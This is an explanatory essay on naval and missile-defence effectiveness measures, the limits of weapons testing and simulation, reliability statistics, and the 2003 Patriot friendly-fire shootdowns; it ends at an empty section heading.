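The U.S. Navy's main measure of how well a ship defends itself is the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that no missile in a raid hits the ship. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe in *Integrated Ship Defense* how engineers used this measure to design the Ship Self-Defense System. Their equations are the salvo and raid formulas above, except that a decoy that lures a missile away counts as much as an interceptor that destroys it. They calculate that the ship must defeat each missile with a probability of about 0.995 to reach a reasonable result against a raid. No single weapon is that good, so the ship typically needs three attempts at each missile, preferably with different kinds of weapon.

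In the worked example, two missiles arrive almost together and each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8. Two interceptors stop both missiles 64% of the time, three 90% and four 97%. Four interceptors split evenly in advance would stop both only 92% of the time, so the example assumes that the ship sees the result of each shot before it picks the next target.

The sensors have to be more reliable than the weapons, because every shot depends on them. Prengaman and colleagues want each sensing function to work about 99.8% of the time. A single radar near a coast may work 95% of the time. With two such radars that fail independently, at least one would work 99.75% of the time. They recommend combining different types of sensors, such as radars on different frequencies and infrared cameras, so that the same clutter or jamming doesn't defeat them all. This is a sensible defence against common-cause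 failure, although their equations still treat the failures as independent.

The measure depends heavily on which raids the Navy chooses. *Modeling and Simulation of System of Systems* (Ortiz, 2006) sets out the plan for the San Antonio class of amphibious ships, the first that had to demonstrate a required value. The plan had 20 combinations of five missile types, two places (the open Mediterranean and the Strait of Hormuz) and two ship conditions (one easy for a missile to detect and one hard). For each combination, a computer would simulate 80 raids, 1,600 in all, which varied by season, time of day and direction of attack. Every raid had the same moderate sea state and no rain. The combat system was set to respond automatically, with a time delay to represent the operator who launches decoys.

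The overall figure is the average of the 20 scores, so it can hide a weakness. A ship that stopped every raid by four of the five missile types and none by the fifth would still score 0.8. Ortiz's plan also calls for a separate score for each missile type. These scores would reveal the weakness, which makes them more useful than the overall figure.

DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, explains in *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* that the Navy relies on simulation because live firings are expensive and dangerous. DOT&E's *DDG 1000 Zumwalt-Class Destroyer* reports that the Navy completed the simulated raids for that class in May 2025, but that the office still had too little data to determine how effective the ships are.

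### Overload

The raid formula treats the chance of stopping each missile as constant, however many arrive, but a battery can engage only a limited number at once. *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system* (Armstrong, 2014) examines what happens beyond that limit, using a model that includes inaccurate rockets, failed interceptions and civilians who take shelter. Armstrong found that performance can be highly sensitive to the number of rockets that arrive together, and that systems with higher interception rates are more "fragile" when overloaded.

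A much simpler version of the calculation shows why. Suppose a battery can engage 20 rockets at once and stops 90% of those it engages. If 20 rockets arrive, 2 get through. If 30 arrive, the extra 10 are not engaged and 12 get through, six times as many. A battery that stops only 50% lets through 10 out of 20 and 20 out of 30, which is double. The better battery lets fewer rockets through in both cases, so its fragility is not a reason to buy the worse one. But the fragility does make a battery's good record against small raids a poor guide to how it will perform against a large one. INFORMS (2014), the society that published Armstrong's paper, summarises the finding by saying that losses rise slowly at first and then climb drastically.

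### Wrong targets, debris and empty launchers

These formulas don't count shots at the wrong thing, such as the gun's shot at the wave, so Prengaman and colleagues set separate limits on false actions. The system is allowed one false alert to its operators every 24 hours, one automatic gun firing at a false target every 10x hours, and one automatic missile firing at a false target every 100x hours, where x is classified. The limit is stricter for missiles because a missile fired by mistake costs more and does more harm. Officers can also choose a "sensitive" setting, which lets the system fire on weaker evidence and allows more false shots. A success rate therefore means little without the false-shot rate at the same setting. The simulations in Ortiz's plan can't measure the false-shot rate because their scripts keep other ships and aircraft from interfering with the engagement.

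Classification errors can also make a success rate look better than it is. A rocket that Iron Dome wrongly classifies as harmless gets no interceptor, so it may never be counted as an attempted interception. INFORMS suggests that such errors could partly explain why Iron Dome's supporters and critics report such different rates. Even without errors, the rate depends heavily on what is counted. For a single round of fighting, The National Interest's *Rocket Killer* gives an interception rate of 86% but also says that 35% of all projectiles were shot down.

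A "kill" can also leave something dangerous in the air. After the Gulf War, the U.S. Army counted an interception as successful if it knocked the warhead far enough off course to spare the intended target, even though the warhead would still land somewhere. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) reports that more than half of the ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel carried cluster munitions, which scattered damage over wide areas even when the defence intercepted the missile. In these cases, people on the ground need to know the chance that nothing harmful will land where they are, rather than the chance that the missile will be hit.

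Finally, the formulas apply only when an interceptor is available for every shot, and decoys can use up the supply. If an attacker adds two convincing decoys to each of ten warheads, the defence has to shoot at 30 objects, so a stock of 100 interceptors allows about three shots at each instead of ten. Restocking is also expensive. Israel spent $200 million to resupply Iron Dome after the fighting of 2012, or about $475,000 for each rocket intercepted, according to INFORMS.

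When interceptors are scarce, firing one at each missile can stop more missiles than firing salvos. Suppose 20 missiles approach a battery with 20 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8. If the battery fires two interceptors at each missile, it has a 0.96 chance of stopping each of the first ten but has none left for the other ten, so it stops 9.6 on average. If it fires one at each missile, it stops 16 on average.

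## How the weapons are tested and what the tests prove

No navy can afford to fire thousands of missiles to measure the kill probabilities used in these formulas. Testers instead rely on laboratory runs, a few live shots, and simulations, and the simulations supply most of the numbers.

### From the laboratory to the crew

In developmental testing, contractors, universities and government laboratories look for faults while the design can still change. In operational testing, service crews use the finished weapon in conditions as realistic as the testers can make them. These definitions come from *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for the U.S. Congress.

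In much of the laboratory work, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers feed simulated radar signals to the weapon's real computers. The computers process the simulated echoes as they would real ones, up to the order to launch, but no missile is fired. Engineers can run the same raid a hundred times, moving one attacking missile slightly each time, and find software faults cheaply. These tests don't show how the weapon handles an echo that nobody thought to simulate, such as the one from the waves that set off the frigate's gun.

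Live shots are much rarer. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a review of American defences against ballistic missiles, lists 22 tests and exercises in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Crews fired interceptors at targets in only three, and DOT&E's staff observed one of those. The rest were mostly laboratory runs, cyber tests, simulations, and flights in which sensors tracked a missile but crews didn't fire at it.

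The raids staged in live tests are also small. The destroyer Carl M. Levin faced two short-range ballistic missile targets and two drones imitating slow anti-ship missiles in a test against simultaneous threats, according to Defense Daily's *Destroyer Successfully Tests First Simultaneous Intercepts Of Ballistic Missiles And Drones*. The last developmental test of the self-defence system for the carrier Gerald R. Ford used two targets, Naval Technology reports. Iran's opening salvos in June 2025 were at least ten times as large.

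Live tests are expensive, so testers use each one for several purposes. In March 2024 the destroyer Jack H. Lucas took part in a test against one medium-range ballistic missile target. DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer* explains that the event counted towards the operational testing of a new radar, a new version of the ship and a new generation of Aegis software. Sharing the test saves money, but it gives the three programmes evidence from only one test between them.

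### The ship without a crew

A ship's last defences are particularly hard to test, because the most informative targets come close to the ship. If the weapon misses, or hits too late, the target or its wreckage could kill sailors. Since 2006 the Navy has therefore used the ex-Paul F. Foster, an old destroyer that operators steer by remote control while its weapons fire at incoming targets.

The ship is in poor condition. GAO's auditors visited it in 2024 and found so much corrosion that workers often couldn't weld the hull and used composite patches instead. Cleaning one tank with low-pressure water blew a hole in it. The ship has not been in dry dock since 2012, and its remote steering has communication errors.

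The Navy expects to deactivate the ship in fiscal 2029 and has not chosen a replacement. In October 2024 the Secretary of the Navy extended the service of the five destroyers that officials had identified as candidates. Acquisition officials told GAO that they have no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029, but the Navy's own operational testers and DOT&E both expect to need one. The testers have the better argument, because the acquisition officials' answer depends on current programmes finishing on time, and GAO notes that shipbuilding tests are routinely late. The Navy has little room for delay, because it plans to begin operational tests of the next version of its self-defence software on the old ship only in fiscal 2027, according to DOT&E.

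### Targets that stand in for enemy missiles

Testers rarely have real enemy missiles to shoot at, so they use surrogates, which are aircraft or rockets that imitate a missile's size, speed and path. The Navy's main supersonic surrogate is the GQM-163, and its slower one is the BQM-177. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the GQM-163 needs more range and cannot yet reproduce the evasive turns of supersonic anti-ship missiles or the steep dives that some of them make. It also says that both surrogates need better jammers and that the Navy has no surrogate for missiles that approach below the speed of sound and then accelerate past it.

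Most of these gaps make the tests easier than combat. An interceptor has to turn harder to hit a target that is turning hard, so a kill probability measured against targets that fly straighter is probably too high. A test without a realistic jammer also leaves out a likely source of common-cause failure.

The Navy is working on better manoeuvres for the GQM-163 and new jammers for both targets. But DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than American testers develop targets and computer models to represent them. It recommends "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary systematically to explore a range of possible missiles instead of imitating one that intelligence agencies already know about.

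### How a few shots support thousands of simulated ones

A live shot demonstrates the weapon and also checks the simulation. Engineers simulate the same engagement, using the recorded weather and target path, and compare when the radar detected the target, when the system launched, how the interceptor flew and how close it came. If the results match well enough, they use the simulation for raids that nobody will ever test live, such as the 1,600 in Ortiz's plan.

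The Pentagon vets a simulation in three steps. Verification checks that the simulation does what its designers specified, and validation checks that its results match the real world. In accreditation, an official accepts the simulation for a stated use.

Comparing only hits and misses would be a weak check of a simulation. If the simulation predicts a kill probability of 0.9, four hits out of four would fit that prediction, but a weapon with a kill probability of 0.6 would also hit all four targets 13% of the time. Engineers learn much more from detection ranges and flight paths, since a single shot yields hundreds of measurements. But those measurements all come from one target on one day, and close agreement on a target that flies straight doesn't show that the simulated interceptor would behave correctly against one that weaves.

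Simulation can work very well with enough data. Navy officials told GAO that one of their simulations had cut the number of live tests by at least half and saved millions of dollars. That simulation took decades of steady funding and extensive data collection, which most programmes don't get.

In early 2025, unplanned maintenance prevented the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford from carrying out a series of live firings against surrogate anti-ship missiles, and DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier* reports that the Navy had not rescheduled them. The Navy needs the firings to validate the simulation that predicts how the carrier would fare against the full range of anti-ship missiles. Results from other ships are a poor substitute because no other ship has the same pair of radars. The carrier first deployed in May 2023, so its crew has relied on these defences for years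 without the evidence the firings would provide.

The simulated raids for the Zumwalt-class destroyers are complete, but DOT&E and the Navy's testers are still working out what the simulation can appropriately be used for. A simulation needs a good model of the enemy missile as well as of the ship, because if the simulated missile turns too slowly, the result will be wrong even if the ship is modelled perfectly. Good missile models are scarce. According to DOT&E, recent programmes for shipboard electronic warfare, which includes jamming and decoys, had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

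### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot batteries have fought in Ukraine, but the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, has no access to the U.S. Army's data on how they performed there. DOT&E also reports that Patriot lacks an accredited model for tests of the wider missile defence system. It says only that Patriot "showed some capability" against the salvo Iran fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. The same month, in a developmental test of new software, Patriot destroyed a manoeuvring target that carried a jammer and stood in for an aircraft or cruise missile. DOT&E therefore has less evidence about Patriot than the system's years of combat would suggest, though the Army presumably has more.

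Combat data can fill some of the gaps that test targets leave, because the missiles are real. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of the American systems, has used its analysis of recent fighting to improve software and to decide what future tests should include. But nobody controls the conditions in combat, and an analyst often can't tell whether a missile that missed would have missed even if no interceptor had been fired.

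A ship can enter service with new Aegis software years before anyone can judge how well it works. The Navy received the first destroyer with Baseline 10, the newest generation of Aegis, in June 2023. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that there is too little data to determine whether Baseline 10 is effective. The Navy expects to validate its simulation and finish operational testing in fiscal 2028, about five years after delivery. DOT&E judged one version of the previous generation unsuitable for operations because of its low reliability and availability, and a March 2025 exercise on the cruiser Chosin revealed problems with tracking. Mechanical trouble aboard the ship cut that exercise short.

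### Who checks the testers

DOT&E approves the plans for operational tests and reports the results to Congress. In fiscal 2025 it assessed the testing of 26 systems, from body armour to ships, and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. Its findings over the previous nine years were similar.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a reduction from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Senator Warren's office (2025), which opposed the order, put the cuts at 74% of the staff and almost 80% of the budget.

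GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the most detailed count, but it covers only authorised civilian posts. These fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Posts in the naval group fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They believe the cuts make it more likely that crews will receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. DOT&E also reduced its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons, so each officer would have had fewer programmes if staffing had stayed the same. The staff's concern is still credible, because noticing that a target is too easy or a simulation is out of date requires knowing the weapon well.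 Commanders and the lawyers who review new weapons depend on that knowledge.

### What a clean record proves

Even a set of realistic tests with no failures proves less than many people would expect. If a weapon fails each test independently with an unknown probability q, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − q)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To find the 95% upper limit on q, statisticians take the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

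(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 20 tests this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests in a row without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a weapon that fails one time in seven. The weapon may well be much better than that, but the count alone can't show it. A single failure among the 20 tests would raise the limit to 22%.

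Proving the reliability of the American homeland defence against long-range missiles by live firing would take an impractical number of interceptors. These are meant to destroy warheads in the middle of their flight. To show that a salvo of four stops a single warhead at least 95% of the time, testers would need 59 successful salvos in a row, or 236 interceptors. None of the 22 events in fiscal 2025 included firing an interceptor at a target. In a June 2025 test, a new radar tracked a missile resembling an intercontinental one and passed on the data, and the system simulated the interception. The test provided evidence about the early steps of the engagement, but not about whether the interceptor would get close enough to destroy the warhead.

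DOT&E says the system has shown it can defend against "a small number" of missiles that use simple countermeasures, provided that the whole network of sensors supports it. These qualifications describe the tested conditions, meaning the range of targets, surroundings and system states in which testers have measured performance. DOT&E adds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability, which makes the tests less realistic. Such a test shows that the new capability can work, but gives little evidence of how often the whole system would work against an unexpected attack.

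### Rare mistakes

A 14% failure rate may be tolerable for an interceptor, since the ship can often fire another, but it would be disastrous for a system that has to tell airliners from missiles. Even a much lower error rate can be dangerous and hard to detect in tests. If a hypothetical battery wrongly classifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as a missile, testers who fly 100 friendly aircraft past it have a 99% chance of seeing no mistakes. The same battery would make the mistake about once every 50 days beside an air route with 200 flights a day.

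To show that the battery misidentifies fewer than one in 10,000 aircraft, testers need about 30,000 in a row without a mistake. This is practical in ordinary traffic because no missiles have to be fired. Testers could switch off the launchers and record how the battery classifies passing airliners, and 30,000 would pass along that route in five months.

Those flights are too much alike. Many are the same airliners on the same routes at the same heights, so 30,000 of them amount to far fewer independent tests. Hardly any resemble the cases that crews most need to know about, such as a damaged friendly jet with a dead radio returning through a raid. If the test data include only 20 such cases, the limit for them is 14%, however many airliners the battery has classified correctly.

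### The operational profile

A weapon's operational profile is the mix of conditions it will meet in use, with the share of each. If testers choose cases at random in those proportions, the 3/n limit applies to the failure rate in use. The limit no longer holds if the conditions change.

Ortiz's plan for the San Antonio class contains a crude profile of this kind. The overall score is a plain average, so it treats raids in the Strait of Hormuz and the open Mediterranean as equally likely. A ship that will spend its whole deployment in the strait needs a different average.

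Random testing can also miss rare conditions. If large raids make up 5% of a profile, 20 randomly chosen tests include none of them 36% of the time, and a weapon that fails every large raid can then pass every test. Testers can avoid this by testing each condition separately, but dividing 20 tests among five conditions leaves only four for each. Four tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% in that condition.

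### The limits on testing software

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out, because a fault in the code has an effect only when certain inputs occur together, and those inputs arrive more or less at random. The same arithmetic therefore applies, and two papers from 1993 show how severe the consequences are.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers software whose failure could crash an aircraft. The usual goal for such systems was less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

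Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, then extrapolate, but the extrapolation can't be checked at such low failure rates. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. That works as well as hoped only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so several versions can fail together from a common cause, as interceptors can.

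Defensive weapons usually have less demanding goals. If a navy wanted to show that its system would order less than one false missile launch in 10,000 hours, it would need 30,000 hours without one. Forty ships could provide that in about a month by running their systems continuously with the missiles locked and recording every order to fire. However, all forty would need the same software, because a new version may contain new faults and hours run on the old version don't automatically count towards it. The US Navy has planned six successive versions within the previous generation of Aegis alone.

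Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident someone should be after seeing a system run without failure. For a person who begins with almost no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will run for another s hours is roughly

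t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10 is about 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. A similar calculation for separate shots gives a weapon that has passed 20 tests without a failure about an even chance of passing 20 more. Claiming much higher reliability requires strong evidence from outside the test record.

### Evidence beyond the count

Engineers can fairly reply that they do have such evidence. They start designing an interceptor with some idea of whether it will work, because the motor, seeker and warhead each follow physics they understand. They can also test the parts much more cheaply than the whole. Three hundred motor firings without a failure are good evidence that the motor's failure rate is no more than about 1%, provided that the test stand reproduces the cold, vibration and years of storage it will undergo at sea.

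Engineers can also read the gun's code and confirm that no track slower than a set minimum speed will trigger it. This check covers every speed below the minimum, which no number of trials could do, but the radar may still report the wrong speed.

Simulation adds evidence when testers have checked it against live shots on both sides of the case in question. If it matches real shots at targets flying at 5 metres and at 15 metres, it is probably right about 10 metres. If every live target flew straight, its predictions for a weaving missile are less reliable, and running it another thousand times would make those predictions more precise without showing whether they are correct.

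A few live shots can add a lot to such evidence because they are good at revealing large mistakes. Suppose engineers have strong reasons to believe a weapon fails only 1% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that they have overlooked a flaw that makes it fail 20% of the time. A weapon with the flaw would pass 20 tests in a row only about 1% of the time, while a sound one would do so 82% of the time. Passing all 20 tests therefore reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to less than 0.2%. For the same 20 tests, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 15% on the failure rate because it does not use what the engineers already knew.

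That calculation holds only if the tests can reveal the flaw. If the engineers misjudged how an enemy missile turns, and the surrogate target can't turn that way, sound and flawed weapons pass equally often. The chance of a flaw then stays at 10%, whether the weapon passes 20 tests or 3,000.

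## How targets are misidentified

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets over Iraq in 2003. Years earlier, a series of operational tests had shown the system mistaking one type of object for another, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the U.S. Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its users. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover it.

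### How fixed rules sort tracks

A rule-based classifier applies preset tests to each track, and some of them are more useful than others.

Speed helps distinguish small drones, which are slow, and ballistic missiles, which are very fast, but jets, cruise missiles and several other weapons share the range in between. Altitude helps identify ballistic missiles, which come down from heights that no aircraft reaches. Heading shows whether the object is flying towards the battery or something it protects. The strength of the radar return, or echo, gives a rough idea of size, but it also depends on the angle, and a fighter usually reflects much less from the nose than from the side. Of these tests, only IFF directly concerns whose side the object is on.

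Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, are particularly hard to tell apart from aircraft. Aircraft launch them, so they start at an aircraft's height, and they often aren't much faster than one. The following example applies an invented rule for recognising these missiles to a friendly jet that is 15 kilometres from a Patriot battery and descending towards an airfield behind it. The jet's IFF transponder (the radio that answers the coded question) is broken.

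| Test | Range for an anti-radiation missile | The jet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 200 to 1,200 m/s | 250 m/s | fits |
| Altitude | below 15,000 m | 5,500 m | fits |
| Vertical motion | descending | sinking at 25 m/s | fits |
| Heading | within 10° of the battery | 4° off | fits |
| Radar return | small | small, seen from the nose | fits |
| IFF | no reply | no reply | fits |

The system classifies the jet as a missile. The six matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any fighter returning to that airfield would pass the first five tests. The classification therefore depends on the sixth test, which the jet passes because a part has failed.

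A stricter rule could use flight paths to tell the jet from a missile. The jet will reach the battery in 60 seconds, having descended 1,500 metres to an altitude of 4,000 metres. A missile aimed at the radar has to descend all 5,500 metres in the same time, an average of 92 metres per second. Engineers could add a seventh test, requiring that the object's current path lead to within 2 kilometres of the radar. The jet would fail this test and not be classified as a missile, but a missile that cruises at 5,500 metres and dives only at the end would also fail it until it dived. If that missile dives almost vertically at 500 metres per second, the battery has 11 seconds to recognise it and shoot it down.

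### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry.

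The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The summary does not include the firing mode, but it describes the launch as the crew's own decision, which their rules of engagement permitted as self-defence.

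Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had written them to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as soon as it started down. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. To tighten the criteria in the field, soldiers would have needed to know the system's preset values. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper on lessons from the war, says soldiers had minimal general knowledge of these values and their effect on the battle.

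IFF failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during the flight. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The air forces had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but a crew who didn't know theirs was broken would have had no reason to follow it. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though it may have made no difference, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

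American and British officials emphasised different causes. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame, and the RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, starting with the classification criteria. The British explanation is better because some transponders will always fail in a war with thousands of flights, and a rule that treats a jet with a failed transponder as a missile will eventually kill someone.

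### Tracks with nothing behind them

A classifier can also apply a sensible rule to an object that doesn't exist. About 12 hours before the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override", according to a battle log quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). Nobody was hurt. The battery was evidently in automatic mode, and the crew had too little time to stop the shot.

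Patriot also fired at false targets in the Gulf War of 1991. The U.S. Department of Defense's *VI. False Alarms and False Targets* dates the first reactions to false targets to 18 January, two days before the first ballistic missile attack on the region around Kuwait. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire until units switched to manual mode. A wartime Army document recorded the events of 18 January near Dhahran as the interception of a Scud missile, so anyone calculating a kill probability from that document would have counted a shot at a false target as a success.

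Radars that cover the same area can create false tracks for each other. A radar works out distance from the delay between its own pulse and the echo. If it mistakes a neighbour's pulse for its own echo, it calculates a distance where there is no object. Several of these false detections in a line can become a track, like the waves that set off the frigate's gun. There were many opportunities for this in 2003, when the coalition had up to 62 Patriot batteries in the region.

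A false track may also explain the second shootdown. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed one of two American F/A-18s flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, near Karbala in central Iraq. In all the accounts, Patriot units believed they were dealing with an Iraqi missile, but the accounts differ on what the radar had detected and who fired.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's account. A battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted its command centre, which also identified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The reports made everyone more confident that the jet was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain in its summary how anyone could confuse a plane with a much faster missile.

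According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and the system had not mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before any shot, but had left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. An officer at battalion headquarters, wanting only to be prepared, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, searched for a missile, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

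Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third version, from a 2019 analysis, in which the Patriot system recommended the shot and an operator approved it without independently checking the evidence.

Hawley's account explains what the official one does not, because a false track can have a missile's speed even if the only real object nearby is a jet. He also led the Army's study of the human causes of both shootdowns, and his team read documents from the boards of inquiry. But his own 2007 report says that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so it remains unclear whether the track was false or the jet itself was misclassified. None of the three versions gives the jet's IFF state or the exact time available. If Hawley is right, a working transponder might not have helped, because the system was sending its IFF query to a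 place where there was no aircraft.

Different causes of misidentification need different remedies. Tighter criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile would probably have saved the Tornado. But they would not filter out a false track that has exactly the speed and path of a ballistic missile, so engineers have to prevent such tracks in the radar or the tracking software.

### Batteries without a wider picture

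Another radar, or an air traffic controller with a list of flights, could have corrected either mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the links needed to share and compare tracks between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft were "simply not there". A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

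The battery that shot down the Tornado had extremely poor communications. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. RAF investigators thought that with a better picture of the surrounding airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The poor links may also explain why the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes.

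The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. That is separate from automatic firing, since a person can still make every decision in an isolated battery, and a well-connected one can fire automatically. The word has caused some confusion. An Army briefing after the war urged that "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units." Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) interprets that as advice against automatic mode, but the Army may well have meant isolated batteries, given how much of the briefing is about communications.

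Isolation also contributed to the third incident, in which a Patriot battery was hit. On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, the battery's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported at the time. According to Government Executive, the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and the radar had wrongly identified the jet as hostile. Nobody was at the console to stop a launch, however much time there was.

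The F-16's IFF state is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weak source, suggests that the Patriot software may have recognised the jet. The pilot had no better information than the battery. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking the aircraft but may have thought it was Iraqi. An American anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot radar within two days of a battery mistaking the Tornado for that type of missile.

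Links between batteries and command centres help identify targets only if they bring in new evidence. A command centre that looks only at a battery's own track adds none. In Central Command's version of the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre were in contact, and each confirmed the others' mistake. Suppose two radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a missile that isn't there. If their errors are independent, both will do so one time in a million, so their agreement is strong evidence that a missile is real. But if the same interference affects both, then when one reports a false missile, the other may nearly always report it too.

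Patriot sites across the region did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw, according to the Army's 2003 paper, though doing so could have warned other units about false tracks. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that by December 2004 the Army had given battalions satellite radios and improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors. Better-connected weapons still sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft. Janes reported that in December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group.

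### Moving the threshold

Tightening a rule reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real threats. Under the seventh test in the invented rule, for example, an object counts as a missile only if its path leads to within a set distance of the radar, which engineers have to choose. Missiles don't always appear to be heading straight for the radar, because they turn and the measurements are imprecise. Suppose that 68% of missiles appear to be heading to within 1 kilometre of the radar, 95% to within 2 kilometres and 99.7% to within 3 kilometres. Suppose also that 2%, 4% and 6% of friendly jets fall within the same limits, that all of these jets meet the other flight tests, and that 1% of jets fail to answer IFF.

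The table applies these rates to 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, assuming each flight passes one battery once. Both totals come from the Defense Science Board's account of the 2003 war, though the missiles it counted were ballistic.

| Limit | Missiles missed, out of 9 | Friendly jets classified as missiles, out of 41,000 | Share of "missile" classifications that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
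| 1 km | 2.9 | 8 | 43% |
| 2 km | 0.45 | 16 | 34% |
| 3 km | 0.03 | 25 | 27% |

None of the limits in the table keeps both kinds of error low. The strictest misses about a third of the missiles and still misclassifies eight jets, while the loosest misses almost no missiles but misclassifies three times as many jets.

The right choice depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do. With the 2-kilometre limit, a classification of "missile" is wrong about twice as often as it is right, so a crew with no other evidence should fire only if letting a real missile through would do at least twice as much harm as a wrong shot. That might be true if the missile would hit a crowded base, but it is much harder to argue if the missile would hit a radar and the wrong shot would hit a jet with two people in it.

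False launches by Israel's Iron Dome, like those at machine-gun fire in March 2018, mostly waste expensive interceptors, while a missed rocket can kill people in a town. It may therefore be sensible to accept quite a few false launches. False launches do more harm when friendly aircraft are nearby or interceptors are running out.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. It prevented further accidents, but it did no visible harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop.

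### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

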